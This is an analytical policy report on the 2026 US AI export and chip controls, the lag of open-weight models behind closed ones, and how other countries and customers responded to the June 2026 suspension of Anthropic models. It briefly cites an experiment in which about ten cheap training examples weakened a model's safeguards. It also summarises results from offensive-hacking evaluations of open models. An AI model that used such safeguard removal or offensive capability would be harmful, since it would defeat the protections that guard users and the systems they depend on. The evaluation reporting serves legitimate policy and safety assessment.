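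Gomes proposes moving control from the weights to the hardware. Chips would keep verifiable records of their work, unverified jobs would have limited computing power, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. People could still download models freely, but the system could help detect a large training run or thousands of research agents running in secret.

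Limits on computing power built into chips would do less to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Almost any such limit would allow a job that small. Chips already in use also lack the necessary features, and the limits would cover China's laboratories only if China built those features into its own chips.

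### People and published methods

A laboratory needs skilled people to build its own research agent, and Chinese developers have many of them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) discusses how a fairly small Chinese model could match leading public American ones. The simplest explanation it gives is that the model's developer, Z.ai, is very good at this work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. Z.ai was founded in 2019 and released its first GLM model in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

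Skill can also make up for missing chips and data. On November 23, with GLM-5.5 behind schedule, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai made up for part of the delay with a better method, which no American control restricts.

Export law has little effect on researchers who change jobs, since most methods for training ordinary models need no license. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted what American citizens may do for Chinese makers of advanced chips, but it has no similar general rule for AI developers. An American engineer can usually take a job at a Chinese AI laboratory unless the work is for weapons or military intelligence.

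Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take confidential files or reveal secret methods, but they still remember which approaches failed. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

A government could forbid AI companies to hire foreigners, or forbid researchers to leave the country. But American companies rely heavily on Chinese researchers, so a hiring ban would deprive them of valuable staff and might send those researchers to Chinese rivals. Secrecy within the companies does more to slow the spread of research capability. Leading American developers now publish few of their best training methods, which slows foreign competitors without any government order but also slows American universities and start-ups.

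### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models shows how long a laboratory has to wait before it can download a model that matches the closed ones others already pay to use. Testers measure it by finding the earliest closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between the two releases.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited as a sign of how fast Chinese models were advancing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities the same month.

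Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, and the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. The scores include credit for partial progress toward a working attack. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5.

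Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and an intentional way in, so real companies should be harder to attack. But a person with the weights can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

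The joint assessment did not express Kimi K3's lag in months, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had done so for earlier models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but on the simulated network it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

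Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a slightly longer lag in a newer measurement, from October 16. GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking, matched the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the longer lag does not mean that the gap grew between July and October.

Hacking scores are an imperfect guide to research ability, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other skills. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 more broadly and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

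The nearest thing to a comparison on AI research comes from 2025, when METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models on a mix of ordinary software tasks and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 performed like the best models from late 2024. Because METR combined the two kinds of tasks, the result does not isolate research ability. It is also old for such a fast-moving field.

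| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Software and AI research tasks | DeepSeek, mid-2025 | Roughly half a year |
| Digital Watch on CAISI's tests, spring 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
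| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of about four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not. Research consists largely of problems nobody has prepared for, so the longer estimates may be more accurate for research agents.

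All these figures compare released models. If a developer keeps a much stronger model for its own staff, its lead over open models is longer than the figures show.

### Is a delay of months worth having?

Supporters of controls can accept that every ability eventually spreads and still want it to spread later. A few months matter more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model that is m months ahead can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

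2^(m/3.6)

A four-month lag gives a factor of 2.2, and an eight-month lag gives 4.7. If open models lag by four to eight months on METR's tasks, the best open model has a horizon of about 6 to 12 hours when the best public closed model has a horizon of 27 hours. If horizons doubled only once a year, an eight-month lag would give a factor of 1.6.

In METR's pilot, moving from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 gave a 1.8-fold speed-up, which suggests how much such a lag could slow a laboratory. GLM-5.2 came out the same month as Fable 5 and matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. If it also matched Opus 4.6 at research, a laboratory that had to use it would have taken almost twice as long as one with Fable 5 on the kind of task in the pilot. The slowdown would probably be smaller on most research.

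A delay also gives defenders time, provided they have access to the better model. Mozilla could use Mythos Preview to fix flaws in Firefox before attackers could download a comparable model. Hospitals, for example, need longer because they usually update their software much more slowly than a browser maker does.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A six-month lead helps defenders fix known flaws, but when it ends, they face the harder problem of keeping up with attackers who have the same tools.

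The important question for competition between countries is whether the lead lasts. Amodei expected a temporary lead to become durable once AI began to improve itself. Published estimates of the lag do not show that yet. Epoch's average lag for open models was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability fell. Unreleased models could be pulling further ahead, but nobody outside the companies can measure that.

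Government controls do not account for the whole lag. Closed developers would be ahead without them because they have more money and chips, keep their methods secret and started from a strong position. The clearest evidence of what the controls add comes from the November 2026 reports on Chinese developers. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the limits on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and BIS may still license some of that computing power.

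The evidence therefore supports a total lag of about four to eight months, and perhaps ten on unfamiliar tasks. Controls on chips and distillation might add between a few weeks and six months or more to the lag of the next Chinese models, depending on the developer. A license requirement for American weights would add almost no further delay, because the leading American developers already keep their best weights to themselves.

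## How other countries and customers responded

Foreign politicians complained loudly about the June 2026 order, which cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two best models for 18 days. There is much less evidence that customers changed suppliers because of it, and most of the national AI programs that governments present as a response began before the order.

### Warnings and sales pitches

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks at the G7 summit on June 17 about getting access to the best models through "trusted partners." The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended.

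*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes former French prime minister Édouard Philippe comparing AI to electricity, which nobody wants a foreigner to be able to unplug. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

Companies saw a chance to sell, among them the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which launched a system called Fugu on June 22. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and performance on a par with Fable 5. But Fugu gets its results largely by passing parts of a task to other companies' models, apparently including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If one supplier cuts it off, it can switch to another, which would have helped in June, when the order applied to a single company.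 An order against all leading American models would leave Fugu with much weaker models to draw on. European customers couldn't buy it at first because Sakana was still working on compliance with EU privacy law.

Palantir, the American military software company, advised customers to keep their own data and model weights. "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate," it wrote. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* points out that Palantir sells software that runs inside customers' own buildings, so the advice also promotes its product. France's foreign intelligence service applied the same reasoning when it replaced Palantir with a French supplier, although no evidence links that decision to the June order.

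Graylin and Rosenwasser count Sakana and Palantir among those that responded to the order. They also include the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 within days, and the city of Rio de Janeiro, which published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The order can explain how Z.ai and Sakana marketed their products, but not why they built them, because training a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a few days and Sakana had already tested Fugu with nearly 500 users.

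### What customers did

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each developer's share of traffic for four weeks in June. The table combines the shares of the four Chinese developers other than Z.ai.

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
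| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The totals don't strongly support the post's conclusion that Z.ai took Anthropic's customers, because the Chinese developers' combined share was slightly lower at the end of June than at the start. Z.ai seems to have gained share mostly from other Chinese companies. The zeros also appear to leave out Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, which had almost 2% of the traffic in early June.

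Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from its peak, but the peak includes the days when Fable 5 was new. Total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's own traffic went from

0.191 × 24 ≈ 4.6 trillion to 0.176 × 32 ≈ 5.6 trillion

tokens a week. It handled about a fifth more traffic with its two best models switched off than in the week before it released Fable 5. It might have grown faster without the order, but GLM-5.2 came out during the shutdown at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so nobody can separate the two effects.

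American companies had begun moving to Chinese models months before. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* cites a CNBC investigation that found these models handled at least 30% of companies' OpenRouter traffic every week from February 8, up from an average of 11% over the previous twelve months. Companies switched mainly for the price, which was 60 to 90% lower than American developers charged.

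OpenRouter exists to make switching between models easy, so its customers are not typical. Ramp, which handles business spending, has a broader group of customers. Fortune (2026) reports that among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the share paying for services that host open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. The shift is real but small, and two figures six months apart can't show whether it sped up in June.

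None of these figures covers European customers separately, though they had the most reason to leave. CEPA, a think tank, asserts that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. The head of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company that would benefit if they switched, says conversations with customers have changed. Neither says how many contracts have changed.

### The case that little changed

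In *The Anthropic episode*, legal scholar Théodore Christakis rejects the popular European view of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Americans lost the two models as well, and Anthropic's other models kept running everywhere. He thinks officials wanted the models offline for all users and chose export law because it was the quickest tool they had. But he accepts that Europe's dependence is real, since one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models.

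The commercial damage also seems to have been limited. The research firm Forrester judged the direct loss small because companies had only had three days to adopt Fable 5. The forecasting company FutureSearch's bad-case estimate of Anthropic's valuation was about $627 billion during the shutdown and $720 billion after it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices.

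Customers who wanted to leave had no obvious alternative. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, quotes Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, as saying that none is readily available. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of respondents said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

Governments also kept working with Washington. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and critical minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments plan to use American technology when possible and find their own solutions for the rest.

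Little therefore changed in the summer of 2026. More may change in the longer run, because large organizations take years to replace suppliers and the order changed what they expect.

### Why a cut-off works best the first time

Woodward and Rogoyski explain the risk to the United States with a 2019 study by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The study argues that when global networks, such as those carrying banks' payment messages and much internet traffic, run through a state's territory, that state can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Hosted AI models offer both powers, because developers can close accounts and read the traffic.

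Using the chokepoint encourages customers to find a way around it. Suppose a company would lose L if its AI supplier disappeared, and a fallback would avoid a share s of that loss. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is p, the fallback is worth up to

p × s × L

a year. Take a loss of €2 million and a fallback that avoids half of it. If managers put the chance at 0.1%, they should spend no more than €1,000 a year on a fallback. If they put it at 5%, they should spend up to €50,000. Warner says almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before June. An order that does little damage can still raise p for every foreign customer, including those who never used Fable 5.

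A second cut-off would then cost the company €1 million instead of €2 million, so threatening one would achieve less. The United States would also see less of what foreigners do with AI if they fell back on an open-weight model.

Satellite navigation is an example of governments developing their own systems rather than relying on one that the US controls. The US military built GPS and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 meters. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but the military kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. European governments still approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002 because they wanted a service that Washington could not switch off. Russia rebuilt its Soviet-era system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

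The new systems took a long time to build. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and China completed BeiDou's worldwide network in 2020. People kept using GPS, and a modern phone typically combines several systems. But the United States can no longer leave another country without satellite navigation.

AI models become outdated faster than navigation systems, which helps the United States. Galileo's builders could expect that a service that located people to within a few meters would still be useful when it opened. A copy of a 2026 AI model that took 14 years to make would be useless. However, AI customers can download a substitute for part of what they buy, which nobody could do with a satellite.

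### What a middle power can own

Most large national AI programs predate the June order. The European Commission announced its plan for technological independence on June 3, nine days before the order. Nolan reports that the Commission aims to attract €422 billion of investment over a decade and triple the number of data centers within five to seven years, but has not settled who will pay. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

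National AI programs reduce dependence on the United States less than one would expect from their budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner and four fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build their own data centers to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still buy American chips.

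The EU wants four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. Britain's best public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Whether a country can be independent depends on which part of the technology it wants to own. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

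| Part | Can a middle power own it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computers to run models for government and vital services | Yes | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Versions of open-weight models in the national language | Yes | Under $10 million per model |
| Staff who can test and adapt models | Yes | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Control of data and the legal right to audit AI systems | Yes | Modest, mainly legal |
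| Training at the frontier | Not for most | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips |

The price of the last item keeps rising. The hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run have cost about 2.4 times as much each year since 2016. Britain plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. If the trend continues for four years, a leading training run will then cost

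2.4^4 ≈ 33

times what it did in 2026. Shortages of power and capital may slow the trend, but a country would still have to increase its spending every year just to keep its place. It would also need researchers with the leading laboratories' experience, and money alone does not buy that.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months, so matching last year's model keeps getting cheaper. Many countries adapt open-weight models rather than train their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen. A laboratory in Toronto that lost access to American research agents could therefore keep working with tools several months behind the best.

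This fallback also has weak points. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, so a government that has only the file cannot use it. In July, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to defend open weights publicly. China could also stop publishing its best models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough computers to run them and practice switching over. In June, President Trump similarly told American national-security agencies to use several AI suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

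### Guaranteed access

Since no middle power can buy independence in frontier AI, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for access, as they already do for energy and weapons supplies. Under their proposal, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt certain allied users and compensate those it cut off. Allies have something to offer in return. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs.

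Such a deal would have helped the EU in June. The EU had negotiated for weeks to use Mythos for cyber defense, but it lost an offer from Anthropic days after getting it early that month, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU was not among the partners approved on June 26 and was still asking for Mythos on July 1, though it could use a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

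No government seems to have obtained a guarantee of continued access to AI models by December 2026. The G7's discussions of trusted partners did not produce one. Anthropic planned to give Mythos to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a very large data center project, which gives it chips but no right to keep using any model.

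Even Britain, one of the closest US allies, cannot count on early access to American models for safety testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report from October 11 that the administration had dropped the request. Britain regained its early access within weeks, but only because the administration reversed its decision.

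A written promise would have the same weakness, because a later administration could break it. The United States faced this problem with GPS and announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature that degraded the civilian signal. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a copy of a model's weights on an ally's own computers. Export rules have not required a license for that since November 2026, although Commerce could still require one by letter. The bigger obstacle is that a developer would have to trust the ally to protect its most valuable file.
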